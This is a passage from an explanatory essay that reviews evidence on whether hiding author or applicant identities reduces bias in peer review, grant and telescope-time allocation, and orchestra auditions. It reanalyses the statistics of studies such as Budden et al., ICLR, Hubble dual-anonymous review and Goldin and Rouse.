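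Uchida ran a second experiment at the same conference in 2024 to find out why the names mattered, asking reviewers to predict each submission's future. The gap between students and others seemed to come mostly from beliefs about things other than the paper, especially how engaging the talk would be, and partly from mistaken beliefs about the paper's quality. None of the measured beliefs could explain the gap between institutions, which Uchida considers consistent with animus or with a preference for top-ranked institutions. That conclusion is more tentative than the rest, because the unexplained gap could reflect any motive the questions failed to capture, and because the reviewers who answered them were judging different submissions five years after the first experiment.

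The finding about talks also complicates the case for blinding. A conference has good reason to want engaging speakers. If reviewers were right to expect students to give less engaging talks, hiding the names removed information the organisers might have wanted them to consider.

### 530 submissions and a lot of noise

*Blinded versus unblinded review* reports a field experiment on 530 submissions to the conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. The researchers recruited over 100 reviewers and, according to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), randomly assigned half to see authors' names and half to review without them. Every submission got at least three reviews with names and three without. Reviewers judged abstracts of about 600 words.

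Seeing the names led reviewers to favour submissions with senior co-authors and those whose first authors were PhD students or research scientists. The preference for students seems to conflict with the penalty for them at Cosyne. Perhaps reviewers in this field made allowances for beginners, or thought a student with eminent co-authors looked promising. Compared with blind reviewers, those who saw names also rated Asian first authors lower relative to white ones. If the conference had picked its 108 talks by the ratings from reviewers who saw names, 19 would have had an Asian first author, compared with 29 under blind review.

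The results for gender were mixed. Male first authors got slightly higher ratings under both systems, and their advantage was larger when reviewers couldn't see the names. But a high proportion of men among the co-authors lowered ratings under blind review compared with single-blind review. It is hard to explain both results the same way. The team measured many characteristics, and the differences between the two systems for gender, race and seniority all lose statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. These differences are better treated as hypotheses for other trials to test.

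The clearest result, on reliability, is that only 40% of the submissions top-rated under one system were also top-rated under the other. Most of this disagreement would probably have occurred without blinding, so it doesn't show that hiding names transforms the programme.

Suppose that two reviewers' scores for the same submission have a correlation of 0.25, which is about what Uchida found at Cosyne with or without names. The average of three reviewers then has a correlation of 0.5 with the average of three others:

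```
3 × 0.25 / (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.5
```

If the scores follow a bell curve, two such panels will share about 44% of their top fifth even under identical rules. Panels that chose at random would share 20%, and panels with no noise would share 100%. An overlap of 40% is close to what noise alone would produce, so hiding the names may have added little to the disagreement.

Other conferences have had similar results. NeurIPS once had two committees review some of the same submissions in parallel, and Tomkins and colleagues report that 38% to 64% of accepted papers would have been accepted again. Uchida estimated that switching from non-blind to blind scores would have displaced 30% of Cosyne's accepted papers, and attributed about 25 of those 30 percentage points to which reviewers a paper happened to get.

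Timothy Pleskac, one of the researchers, told INFORMS that the noise surprised them most, and suggested that conferences could draw lots among the best submissions. An easier response is to get more reviews per paper, which reduces noise whether or not reviewers see the authors' names. A conference with a small prestige bias and two reviewers per paper might well make more mistakes because it has too few reviewers than because they see the names.

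Among the submissions that became talks, neither the blind nor the unblinded ratings predicted how good the audience's judges found the talk, how many people came or how many questions they asked. This may be partly because only highly rated submissions became talks, so their ratings varied little. Both sets of ratings did predict the quality of posters, for the smaller number of submissions where the researchers could check. An earlier version of *Blinded versus unblinded review* concluded that the preferences of reviewers who saw names did not rest on well-calibrated beliefs. It also warned that blind reviewers, much like the recruiters in the French trial of anonymous CVs, cannot take into account when a submission comes from an under-represented group.

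### An ecology journal and a grant agency

Fox and colleagues (2023) reported a trial at the journal Functional Ecology, which randomly assigned incoming papers to single-blind or double-blind review over about three years. Reviewers rated papers lower when they couldn't see the authors' names, and editors were less likely to invite a revision. Authors in richer countries and in countries where people speak English well lost the most from anonymity. They seem to have benefited from a kind of prestige that the other trials mostly didn't examine. As in Blank's trial, each paper was reviewed under only one system, so the comparison depends on having enough papers in each group.

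Grant applications are harder to anonymise than papers, because the applicant's record is part of the case for funding. Reviewers for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) see who is applying and must assess that person as one of the criteria. Black applicants receive funding at lower rates than white applicants. Nakamura and colleagues (2021) tested whether hiding identities would narrow the gap in scores. They had reviewers score 400 applications from Black scientists, 400 from matched white scientists and 400 from randomly chosen white scientists, each both in its standard form and with identifying details redacted.

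With the standard applications, white scientists scored better than the matched Black scientists by about 0.2 standard deviations. Redaction cut the gap to about 0.1. Black applicants' scores stayed the same and white applicants' scores got worse, which resembles what happened to students and non-students at Cosyne.

One explanation is that a halo effect had favoured white applicants and redaction removed it. Another, which Nakamura and colleagues also discuss, is that scientists write grant applications expecting reviewers to know who they are, and an application that relies heavily on the applicant's record suffers more when that record is redacted. If such applications were more common among white applicants, their scores would fall even without racial bias. The trial can't separate these explanations. Applicants who knew in advance that reviewers wouldn't see their names would presumably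 write differently. Reviewers also scored the applications by mail, without the panel discussion that normally follows, and some could still guess who had applied.

### Where the trials agree, and what they seldom measure

The evidence is most consistent on prestige. In both single-manuscript trials, the same paper did better with a famous name on it. The trials with many papers mostly suggest the same effect, although Blank's differences were small, Uchida's result for institutions was statistically weak, and the WSDM result is open to the objection about false alarms. Since these trials have different weaknesses, it seems unlikely that they are all wrong in the same direction. The size of the effect for an ordinary paper by a moderately well-known author is much less certain. The 25-point difference Huber found between naming a laureate and naming no one is probably close to an upper limit,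 but no trial has measured the effect of intermediate levels of fame.

The results on gender are mixed and often imprecise. Women did slightly better under double-blind review in Blank's trial, but not significantly. At WSDM, having a woman among the authors multiplied the odds of a positive review by 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.11, which is compatible with a large penalty or none. Tomkins and colleagues pooled the WSDM result with six other experimental studies and found a statistically significant effect against women overall. At Cosyne, blinding seemed to narrow the gender gap for women who submitted papers and widen it slightly for women who led the research groups, but neither change was statistically significant. Fox and colleagues found no sign that hiding names changed how women fared compared with men.

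Fewer trials have examined race, and they compare different groups: Asian and white authors at one conference, and Black and white applicants at one agency. *The present and future of peer review*, a research overview, describes such biases as highly sensitive to context, so a result from one field may not apply to another.

Only the Cosyne and Judgment and Decision Making trials checked whether hiding names led to better choices, by following submissions long enough to compare how well reviews with and without names predicted their later success. In both, seeing names did not make reviewers' predictions noticeably better. The other trials measured how names changed the verdicts, which shows that reviewers respond to names but not which verdicts were right. The two exceptions had to measure success by citations, publication and audience ratings, which an author's reputation can influence.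 Researchers who study raters of AI responses can check accuracy more easily, because they can choose questions with known answers and count how often the rater prefers the correct response.

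## What happened when venues switched to blind review

Many journals and conferences have switched to blind review without running a randomised trial. Researchers can compare results from before and after the switch, sometimes using only old tables of contents.

But other things change over the same period. If the share of women in a field is rising, almost any later period will have more papers by women than an earlier one. The usual correction is to find similar venues that didn't switch and subtract their change. If women's share of papers rises by 8 points at the journal that switched and by 4 points at the others, the estimated effect of the switch is 4 points. Economists call this difference-in-differences, and it assumes that all the journals would have changed by the same amount without the switch.

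Subtraction doesn't help if the switch changes who submits. Say women write 25% of a journal's submissions, and it accepts papers by men and women at the same rate. If blind review raises women's share of submissions to 32%, their share of published papers will also rise to 32%, even though reviewers were never biased. This could easily happen. Occam's Typewriter's *Double Blinding* (2008) points out that some authors may choose a journal because they believe blind review will help them.

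### The dispute over Behavioral Ecology

The journal Behavioral Ecology started hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2001. In *Double-blind review favours increased representation of female authors*, Budden, Tregenza and colleagues (2008) compared its papers from the four years before the change with those from the four years after, judging the first author's gender by first name. Women were first authors of 84 of 354 papers before the change and 162 of 513 after it. At Behavioral Ecology and Sociobiology, a very similar journal that kept single-blind review, women's share of first authorships hardly changed. Budden and colleagues concluded that the review policy had caused the increase.

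They also counted papers at four other journals. Bob O'Hara, who became one of their main critics, turned the counts into percentages in a blog post, Deep Thoughts and Silliness' *Gender Differences* (2008):

| Journal | Women's share of first authors, 1997–2000 | 2002–2005 | Change in points (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral Ecology | 23.7% | 31.6% | 7.9 |
| Biological Conservation | 13.8% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
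| Animal Behaviour | 27.4% | 31.6% | 4.2 |
| Landscape Ecology | 19.5% | 23.4% | 3.9 |
| Journal of Biogeography | 14.4% | 16.5% | 2.0 |
| Behavioral Ecology and Sociobiology | 25.1% | 26.3% | 1.3 |

Women's share rose at all six journals. Budden and colleagues tested each journal separately and found a significant rise only at Behavioral Ecology and Biological Conservation. O'Hara objected that separate tests don't show whether Behavioral Ecology changed more than the others. The share at the other five rose by an average of 3.6 points, and from the variation among them O'Hara calculated that a similar journal would have a 95% chance of changing by between −2.3 and 9.6 points. Behavioral Ecology's rise of 7.9 points is within that range.

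Budden replied in the comments that the team had chosen Behavioral Ecology and Sociobiology as the main comparison before seeing any results, and that the other journals cover fields that may be growing at different rates. That is a reasonable defence of the choice, but the comparison still doesn't support the conclusion. Behavioral Ecology's share rose by 6.6 points more than its closest rival's, and a simple calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval for that difference of about −1.5 to 14.6 points, which includes zero.

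Biological Conservation complicates Budden and colleagues' argument. Its instructions suggested that authors could have their names removed for review, but the journal didn't actually hide them. Women's share still rose by nearly 7 points, which Budden and colleagues attributed to more submissions by women. The same explanation could apply to Behavioral Ecology.

Webb, O'Hara and Freckleton then published a reanalysis, which O'Hara (2008) described in a second post also called *Gender Differences*. They plotted women's share at Behavioral Ecology for every year from 1990 to 2007 and found a steady rise, with no visible jump when the policy changed. O'Hara called this "pretty conclusive". It is good evidence against a large jump, but the journal published only about 90 to 130 papers a year around that time, so each year's figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, which is too wide for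 a jump of three or four points to be visible on the plot.

Nature had cited the original finding in an editorial but withdrew its support in a June 2008 correction, which Sandwalk's *Bias Against Female First-Author Papers* (2008) reproduces. Budden and colleagues published a formal reply that disputed the reanalysis but, according to Sandwalk, admitted that their own analysis was open to different interpretations. ScienceWomen's *peer review and gender bias revisited* (2008) reports that the two sides disagreed partly about whether to count authors who gave only their initials. That choice matters little. If we leave out every paper whose first author's gender was unknown, the rise is 9.3 points at Behavioral Ecology and averages 4.3 at the other five journals, so the difference grows from about 4 points to about 5. The other journals also vary more among themselves when counted this way,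 which makes Behavioral Ecology stand out less.

Later studies haven't found new support for the claim. Cox and Montgomerie (2019), in *The cases for and against double-blind reviews*, examined papers from 2010 to 2018. Women accounted for 38% of authorships at Behavioral Ecology and 39% at Behavioral Ecology and Sociobiology, which still showed reviewers authors' names. Cássia-Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the gender bias in ecology and evolution*, looked at seven journals that had switched and found no detectable rise in women as first or last authors. Their estimate is imprecise, partly because they used only the first issue of each year. If women would otherwise have been 40% of first authors, the 95% interval for their share after a switch runs from 31% to 48%. Women's share of papers in ecology has clearly grown for reasons other than blind review, but blind review could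 also have had a modest effect.

### ICLR and the disagreement among its reviewers

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, switched to double-blind review in 2018. Its reviews are public even for rejected papers, so researchers can see how reviewers scored every submission. In *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) studied 5,027 submissions from 2017 to 2020. They measured each paper's prestige by the average number of citations its authors had received by the year of submission, and ranked it against the other papers submitted that year.

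In 2017, when reviewers could see names, papers at the top of this ranking scored about 0.92 points higher than papers at the bottom, on a scale of 1 to 10. Over the next two years, with names hidden, the gap was about 0.82 points. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from −0.36 to 0.55 points, so hiding names may have removed more than half of the gap or none of it.

These figures come from a straight-line fit, which could miss an effect limited to the most famous authors, so Sun and colleagues split the papers into three equal groups by prestige. Between 2017 and 2018, scores fell significantly in the top group but not in the other two. No group changed significantly between 2018 and 2019, when names were hidden in both years. Sun and colleagues concluded that double-blind review had reduced prestige bias.

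O'Hara's objection to the Behavioral Ecology study applies here too, because a significant fall in one group and not in another doesn't show that the falls differ. By the fitted line, scores dropped in 2018 by about 0.3 points at the top of the ranking and 0.2 at the bottom. Much of the top group's fall may have come from stricter reviewers or weaker papers that year. Acceptance rates didn't change noticeably for any group. Sun and colleagues think this is because many papers by prestigious authors were good enough to get in without the extra points.

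Reviewers of the same paper also disagreed more once authors' names were hidden. The standard deviation of each paper's three scores was significantly larger in 2018 than in 2017 for the top and middle groups, and probably for the bottom group (p = 0.08). Sun and colleagues suggest that an author's reputation is a clear signal that reviewers all interpret the same way, while the paper itself is easier to disagree about.

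For the spread of scores to grow under blind review, reviewers must have been relying on the name in place of their own impressions. Removing a bias that raised every reviewer's score equally would leave the scores just as far apart. In the earlier example of two universities, a blind reviewer gives the impression of the paper a weight of 0.556 instead of 0.5, so blind reviewers' scores are about 11% further apart.

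The calculation gives the same result whether or not the university deserves its reputation. We should therefore expect more disagreement if blinding removed either useful information or a prejudice that reviewers shared. To tell which it removed, we need to know whether the decisions got better.

Sun and colleagues found that papers ICLR rejected in 2018, under blind review, received fewer citations over two years than those it rejected in 2017. This could mean that blind reviewers turned away fewer good papers, or that the 2018 submissions were weaker overall. Comparing the accepted papers from each year could help separate these explanations, but Sun and colleagues couldn't compare them fairly because authors had changed when they put papers online. In 2017, 12% appeared after the decision, compared with 55% in 2018. Sun and colleagues also suggest that blind reviewers may be harder on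 novel work, which tends to gather citations slowly.

The citations are slight evidence that reviewers lost a bias rather than useful information. But hiding names may not have caused the disagreement, since reviewers in Uchida's randomised trial agreed with each other about equally with and without names. ICLR may instead have had a different mix of papers or reviewers in 2018.

In 2020 the conference also replaced its ten-point scale with one that had four possible scores. Moving ten percentiles down the prestige ranking was associated with a drop in the chance of acceptance of 3 percentage points before this change and 1.8 afterwards. In *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?*, an article for general readers, Sun describes the new scale as about four times as effective as double-blind review at reducing prestige bias. The estimates are too imprecise to support that ratio, because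 their 95% intervals overlap almost completely. But a coarser scale might reduce bias where hiding names is impractical, perhaps because it gives reviewers fewer ways to express a slight preference.

### Which authors count as prestigious

Average citations are only one way to measure prestige, and a paper by a famous professor and four students would rank fairly low by that measure even though every reviewer would recognise the professor. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It covers 2,439 papers that 56 computer systems conferences accepted in 2017. None of the conferences was switching to blind review, so it compares single-blind and double-blind conferences in the same year. If reviewers favour famous authors, papers at the single-blind conferences should have more of them.

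The figures below are averages for the co-author who ranked highest on each measure. The h-index is the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each.

| Measure of prestige | Single-blind | Double-blind | Higher at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier publications | 272 | 231 | Single-blind |
| h-index | 33.4 | 35.8 | Double-blind |
| Citations per paper | 34.2 | 45.5 | Double-blind |
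| Total citations | 8,378 | 8,908 | No clear difference |

Counting publications to measure prestige shows signs of prestige bias, while using the h-index shows the opposite. Both results are statistically significant, but neither is good evidence about reviewers, because the conferences don't disclose whom they rejected. Authors with a high h-index often seem to prefer the most competitive conferences, which are usually double-blind, and that alone could produce the h-index result. Comparing ICLR before and after it switched to blind review avoids this problem, but the result might still change with another measure of prestige.

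### The Hubble Space Telescope

The Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs Hubble, awards observing time in roughly annual rounds called cycles. *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (Reid, 2014) found that proposals led by men had a higher success rate than those led by women in every cycle from 11 to 21. The gap in any single cycle was small enough to be due to chance. But if men and women had been equally likely to have the higher rate in each cycle, the chance of men having it in all eleven would have been about 1 in 2,000.

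The institute responded by hiding names in stages. In Cycle 22 it took the lead investigator's name off the front page, in Cycle 24 it replaced first names with initials, and in Cycle 25 it listed the team alphabetically without identifying the leader. In Cycle 26, in 2018, it removed all the names and told applicants to write their proposals without revealing who they were.

In Cycle 26, women succeeded with 12 of 138 proposals (8.7%) and men with 28 of 351 (8.0%), according to Reid's *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review*. For comparable large and medium-sized proposals in Cycle 25, the rates had been 13% for women and 24% for men. If one more man and one fewer woman had succeeded in Cycle 26, men would have had the higher rate. That cycle was also unusual because it didn't include small proposals and applicants requested about twelve times the available observing time. *ESA Science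 Programme Missions* (2024) reports that men again had higher success rates in Cycles 27 to 29.

Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, analysed 15,545 proposals over 16 cycles. They estimated that the gap narrowed from 5.0 percentage points in Cycles 11 to 21 to 2.4 points in Cycles 22 to 26, with a 95% interval for the narrowing of 0.1 to 5.1 points. However, the institute fully hid names in only the last of those later cycles. In *STScI Dual-Anonymous Peer Reviews*, Sembach (2021), who was the institute's director, reported an average gap of 5 points through Cycle 25 and 1 point in Cycles 26 to 28, and said that the partial steps had made no significant difference.

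These two accounts are hard to reconcile because most of Johnson and Kirk's "after" period covers cycles when Sembach thought little had changed. *ESA Science Programme Missions* gives average success rates of 25.1% for men and 22.2% for women in Cycles 22 to 25, a gap of 2.9 percentage points. On those figures, the gap had already started to close before the names were removed.

Some of this movement could be luck. In Cycle 24, men led 826 proposals and women led 270. If every proposal had the same 22% chance of acceptance, the gap in acceptance rates would be within about 6 points of zero in 95% of such cycles. The average gap over three cycles would usually be within a little over 3 points of zero. A fall from 5 points over fifteen cycles to 1 point over three is slightly more than chance would normally produce, but a fall from 2.9 points over four cycles to 1 point over three is well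 within the range of chance.

The gap might also have narrowed without any change in policy. Reid had found that men's and women's success rates were closer among investigators with doctorates earned since 2000, who make up a larger share of applicants each year. XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope that had not adopted anonymous proposals, provides a rough comparison. *ESA Science Programme Missions* finds that XMM-Newton's results for men and women were similar to Hubble's after Hubble's change, and that there is no strong case for hiding names at XMM-Newton.

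The selection panels' discussions and grades are more persuasive evidence than the success rates. In Cycle 21, male reviewers working alone gave slightly worse grades to proposals led by women. By Cycles 24 and 25 this difference had disappeared from the preliminary grades, but proposals led by men still did better after the panels met to discuss them. Johnson and Kirk sat in on the Cycle 25 meetings and found that around half of the discussions turned to the applicants. Strolger adds in *Doling out Hubble time with dual anonymous evaluation* that much of this talk was about their track records. In Cycle 27, when names were hidden, none of the discussions Johnson and Kirk watched mentioned the applicants.

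Hiding names was only one reason for that. The institute had also put observers called "levelers" in the panels, with authority to stop a discussion that strayed from the science. Panels did get some information about the applicants after ranking the proposals. They received a description of each leading team's expertise and could flag a team as unqualified, but no panel had done so by February 2021.

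The share of successful proposals whose leaders had never led a Hubble programme before changed much more than the gender gap. It was between 2% and 13% in Cycles 19 to 25, then rose to 15% in Cycle 26, 28% in Cycle 27 and 33% in Cycle 28. STScI's *HST Cycle 33* (2025) reports that it was still 30%. Year-to-year luck can't plausibly explain such a large and lasting increase. But these figures count only successful newcomers, so some of the increase could be due to more newcomers applying once they expected an anonymous review.

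### When authors choose whether to hide their names

Some journals let authors choose whether reviewers see their names. Authors who hide their names probably differ from those who don't, so a difference in acceptance rates between the two groups may not be due to blinding.

A hypothetical journal accepts 25% of papers by established authors and 10% of papers by newcomers, whether or not it hides their names. Established authors submit 600 papers and choose double-blind review for 100 of them, while newcomers submit 400 and choose it for 300. The journal then accepts 55 of the 400 double-blind papers, or about 14%, and 135 of the 600 single-blind papers, or 22.5%. Double-blind review doesn't change any author's chances, but it appears to lower them.

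An author's choice to be anonymous may also influence reviewers. Famous authors have a good reason to leave their names visible, so a reviewer may take a missing name as a sign that the author is unknown. Reviewers can't infer this when every author has to be anonymous.

Johnson and Kirk describe a comparison of two grant programmes that the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a government funder, created in 2014. One mainly assessed the proposed science, and the other mainly assessed the scientist. Across nearly 24,000 applications, women did as well as men in the first programme but worse in the second. This may well reflect bias in judging people, but scientists chose which programme to enter, and the women and men in each may have differed in other ways.

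A journal with optional blinding could learn more about the effect of blinding by hiding names for a random half of the authors who ask for it. Biological Conservation appeared to offer double-blind review but did not practise it. If many authors had accepted the offer, their acceptance rate might have differed from everyone else's, but blinding could not have been the reason.

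## The American orchestra study and the dispute over its numbers

Musicians choose which auditions to enter, much as authors choose where to send a paper, so an orchestra that puts up a screen may hear different people. Most studies of journals had no way to account for this kind of choice, but Goldin and Rouse knew the candidates' names, so they could compare how the same musician fared with and without a screen. Their paper had about 1,500 citations by 2019, according to Hot Air (2019), a conservative news site. Its most famous figure is that a screen makes a woman 50% more likely to advance.

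### Audition files and rosters

None of the five most prestigious American orchestras had more than 12% women until about 1980. By the 1990s the New York Philharmonic was 35% women. Orchestras hire only a few players a year, so women's share of new hires must have risen much more. It was under 10% before 1970, but from the early 1980s it was about 35% in Boston and Chicago and about half in New York.

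Most of the big orchestras started using screens between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. During the same period, they also began to advertise jobs widely, hear far more candidates, and give committees of players a say in decisions that conductors used to make alone. Women were also entering many other professions in larger numbers. The rise in the number of women in orchestras is therefore weak evidence by itself about the effect of screens.

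Goldin and Rouse used two sources to separate these causes. Eight orchestras let them see confidential audition files from the late 1950s to 1995, which recorded who played in each round, who advanced and who won. After exclusions, the files covered 7,065 people in 588 rounds, and Goldin and Rouse worked out each person's sex mostly from first names. They also collected the player lists printed in eleven orchestras' concert programmes, which gave them the sex of 1,128 players who joined between 1970 and 1996.

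The audition sample is large, but screened and unscreened rounds are unevenly spread through it. Some auditions had a semifinal between the preliminary and final rounds. Only 3 of the 137 preliminaries in those auditions were unscreened, and only 28 of the 167 finals were screened. Comparing screened and unscreened rounds within either group therefore leaves very little data on one side.

### Why the same musicians had to be compared

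In the raw data, women did worse relative to men behind a screen. In preliminaries that led straight to a final, their success rate was 1.2 percentage points above men's when the jury could see them and 4.8 points below when it couldn't. In semifinals they went from 7.1 points ahead to 5.9 behind, and in finals from 1.6 ahead to 2.8 behind.

Chance doesn't easily explain all of this. Goldin and Rouse ran one analysis that adjusted for the year, the instrument and features of the audition, but not for who the musician was. In it, a screen lowered women's chances relative to men's by 6.2 points in preliminaries without a semifinal (standard error 2.8) and by 14.2 points in semifinals (standard error 6.6). The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces, and an estimate is usually called statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

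Their explanation is that the screens changed which women auditioned. Suppose 50 women audition without a screen, and 30% of them advance. With a screen, 36% of the same women advance, but the screen also encourages 50 less experienced women to audition, and only 10% of them advance. The success rate for all women falls from 30% to 23%, even though the screen raised the rate for those who would have auditioned anyway.

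This could well have happened, but Goldin and Rouse admit in a footnote that they were unable to show it empirically. Women were a somewhat larger share of the candidates in screened preliminaries. In preliminaries without a semifinal, they were about 37% of candidates with a screen and 33% without one. But their share was rising over time anyway, and a larger group of women isn't necessarily a weaker group. In *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, Fang and O'Flaherty (2020) credit the original study with establishing that screens drew more women to audition, which is a stronger claim than Goldin and Rouse make in the footnote.

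The best support for the explanation that weaker newcomers lowered the average is indirect. If the explanation is right, the result should reverse when each musician is compared only with herself, and in most rounds it did.

### The famous 50 percent

About a quarter of the musicians entered more than one audition. The table covers those who played in the same kind of round both with and without a screen. It counts entries, so one musician can be counted several times in a cell.

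| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6% of 112 | 19.3% of 93 | 20.2% of 247 | 22.5% of 187 |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | 20.0% of 20 | 13.3% of 15 | 8.3% of 12 | 0% of 8 |
| Semifinal | 38.5% of 65 | 56.8% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 | 29.5% of 44 |
| Final | 23.5% of 17 | 8.7% of 23 | 0% of 12 | 13.3% of 15 |
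| Whole audition (hired) | 2.7% of 445 | 1.7% of 599 | 2.6% of 816 | 2.7% of 1,102 |

The 50% figure comes from the top row. Women advanced in 32 of 112 attempts with a screen (28.6%) and 18 of 93 without one (19.3%), a ratio of about 1.48. A simple 95% interval for that ratio runs from an 11% fall in women's chances to a 145% rise.

Men are the control group. Women's rate was 9.3 points higher with the screen and men's was 2.3 points lower, so women gained 11.6 points relative to men. If we treat the four rates as independent, the standard error of that gain is about 7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 26 points.

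The rates aren't independent, because the same people are in both columns. This could make the true uncertainty smaller, since comparing a person with herself removes differences in ability. But repeated entries by the same person also carry less information than entries by different people. The published table doesn't show which effect is larger.

Another problem is that only one orchestra supplied the unscreened preliminaries in this comparison, according to the table's notes. If its juries were unusually hard on women, or its preliminaries differed in some other way that affected women's chances, that difference would look like an effect of the screen.

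Goldin and Rouse also wrote that a screen increases "by severalfold" a woman's chance of winning the final round. The claim is based on women's 4 wins in 17 attempts with a screen and 2 in 23 without. If the screen made no difference, at least four of those six wins would still fall in the screened finals about one time in five. If the wins had split three and three, women's success rates would have been 18% with a screen and 13% without, which is not a severalfold increase.

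### What the regressions add

The paper's main estimates come from regressions that give each musician a separate baseline. In outline, the model is:

```
chance of advancing = this musician's baseline
                    + effect of a screen on everyone
                    + extra effect of a screen on women
                    + effects of year, experience, size of the round, etc.
```

A musician who never auditioned both with and without a screen provides no direct evidence of the screen's effect, because that effect can't be separated from the musician's baseline. These musicians only help to estimate the other effects. The regression for preliminaries without a semifinal has 5,395 entries, but its estimate of the screen's effect depends on 639 of them. For finals, the estimate depends on 67 of 1,127.

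These are the estimates of the extra effect on women with the full set of controls. The intervals are simple calculations from the standard errors.

| Outcome | Extra effect on women (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing from a preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 11.1 | 6.7 | −2.0 to 24.2 |
| Advancing from a preliminary, semifinal to follow | −2.5 | 25.1 | −51.7 to 46.7 |
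| Advancing from a semifinal | −23.5 | 13.3 | −49.6 to 2.6 |
| Winning a final | 33.1 | 18.1 | −2.4 to 68.6 |
| Being hired, all auditions | 0.6 | 1.3 | −1.9 to 3.1 |
| Advancing, rounds pooled, with orchestra effects | 4.1 | 3.9 | −3.5 to 11.7 |

Every interval includes zero. Goldin and Rouse call the gains in preliminaries and finals statistically significant, which is true at the looser 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The loss in semifinals is also significant at the 10% level.

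The effect on hiring matters most to musicians, but it is also the hardest to estimate, because fewer than 3% of candidates win an audition. An effect of one percentage point would be large compared with that rate, but Goldin and Rouse say they would need more data to detect it. They would have needed roughly 13 times as much data to have an 80% chance of finding a one-point effect statistically significant.

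The last row addresses the worry that the orchestras with screens were simply friendlier to women. It uses only three orchestras that changed policy, and gives each orchestra and each musician a separate baseline. Adding the orchestra baselines only lowered the estimate from 4.4 points to 4.1, which is mildly reassuring.

But the same regression gives a reason to treat this estimate carefully. It implies that a screen raised everyone's chance of advancing, including men's, by about 40 percentage points, which is implausible when typical success rates were only 20% to 35%. The likely reason is that the regression pools all the rounds without recording which round was which. Someone who plays in an unscreened final has usually just advanced from a screened preliminary, and most finalists lose, so the screened round looks much easier for that person. Much of this distortion should cancel when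 women are compared with men, but probably not all of it.

In one of several checks on the other estimates, Goldin and Rouse kept only the people who had played both with and without a screen. The gain in preliminaries became 9.5 points, with a standard error of 7.1, and the loss in semifinals became 28.4 points, with a standard error of 14.2. The estimate for finals rose to 40.3 points, but its standard error more than doubled, to 41.5. The finals estimate depends heavily on modelling choices because the data include so few finals.

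### The semifinals

The semifinal result goes against the paper's conclusion. The same women advanced 56.8% of the time without a screen and 38.5% with one, while men did slightly better with the screen. Women's loss relative to men was 25.6 points, with a standard error of about 13, calculated as before. This is slightly stronger statistical evidence than the 11.6-point gain behind the famous 50% figure.

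Goldin and Rouse report that the result holds across periods, instruments and orchestras, and suggest that it may reflect a form of affirmative action. On their account, a committee hesitates to pass a woman through the preliminary round unless it is confident of her ability. The committee hears her again in the semifinal, often on the same day. If she is clearly good enough, a committee that wants more women in the final can advance her, but a screen removes this advantage by hiding who she is.

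This explanation is coherent, and one detail supports it. The conductor normally joined the jury only for the final, so the people who might have been helping women in the semifinal weren't quite the same people who chose the winner. But Goldin and Rouse offered the explanation after seeing the result. If a gain for women is evidence that juries had been biased against them, and a loss is evidence that juries had been helping them, then no result could have counted against the idea that screens make juries more impartial. A simpler possibility is that some of these differences, in both directions, are noise.

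If the affirmative-action explanation is right, the screen made the semifinals more impartial and reduced women's chances of reaching the final, much as anonymous CVs reduced minority candidates' chances of getting an interview in the French trial.

Goldin and Rouse base their case on what they call the weight of the evidence, meaning all the estimates together. A rough test of that is to average the four estimates for separate rounds, giving more weight to the precise ones. The result is a gain for women of about 6.5 points, with a standard error of about 5.5. This calculation ignores the overlap of musicians between rounds, and an average may not mean much if screens helped in some rounds and hurt in others. Still, it seems a fair summary of the audition records, which suggest that the screen helped women but don't rule out no effect.

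### From 7.5 points to 30 percent

The other widely cited claim, that screens explain about 30% of the rise in women among new hires, comes from the rosters. Goldin and Rouse estimated that the chance that a new member was a woman rose by 7.5 percentage points when an orchestra started using screens, after allowing for each orchestra's own starting level and steady trend.

Women's share of new hires had risen 25 points, from about 10% before 1970 to about 35% in the 1990s. Dividing 7.5 by 25 gives 30%.

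The effect on the orchestras' membership can be estimated from the effect on hiring. Suppose an orchestra of 100 players, 10 of them women, replaces two players a year for 25 years. If 17.5% of the 50 new hires are women instead of 10%, the orchestra ends up with 13.75 women, an increase of 3.75. The actual increase was about 15, so the screens would account for about a quarter of it.

The arithmetic is correct, but Goldin and Rouse point out that the 7.5-point estimate is not statistically significant. Its standard error, converted to the same scale, is about 5.8 points, which gives the 30% figure a 95% confidence interval of about −15% to 75%.

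The estimate may also be too high. The roster analysis controls for a steady trend at each orchestra, but this doesn't account for a general surge in women's hiring. Goldin and Rouse's graphs show women's share of new hires climbing across the group in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when some of the orchestras were adopting screens. The estimated effect of screens would include part of any such surge.

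Goldin and Rouse reached a similar figure from the audition records, attributing about a third of the rise in women's share of hires to the screen. They assumed 30 candidates per audition, with women's share of candidates growing from 20% to 30%. On those assumptions, the average woman's chance of winning must have risen by 2.2 points for women to go from 10% to 35% of hires. They credited the screen with half of that increase, because one version of their regression put its effect on women's hiring at 1.1 points. The version with full controls put it at 0.6 points, which would explain a little under a fifth of the rise in women's share of hires. With the standard error of 1.3 points, the range around their preferred figure runs from about −43% to 109%. Both methods arrive at around 30%, but each is so uncertain that the agreement could easily be luck.

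### The criticisms of 2019

For almost two decades, few people seem to have looked closely at these tables. The data scientist Jonatan Pallesen (2019), in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, wrote that he had never heard anything sceptical about the study. He pointed out that its unadjusted results show the opposite of what it claims, that its comparison of the same musicians is too small to support any conclusion, and that it contains no statistically significant evidence that screens help women.

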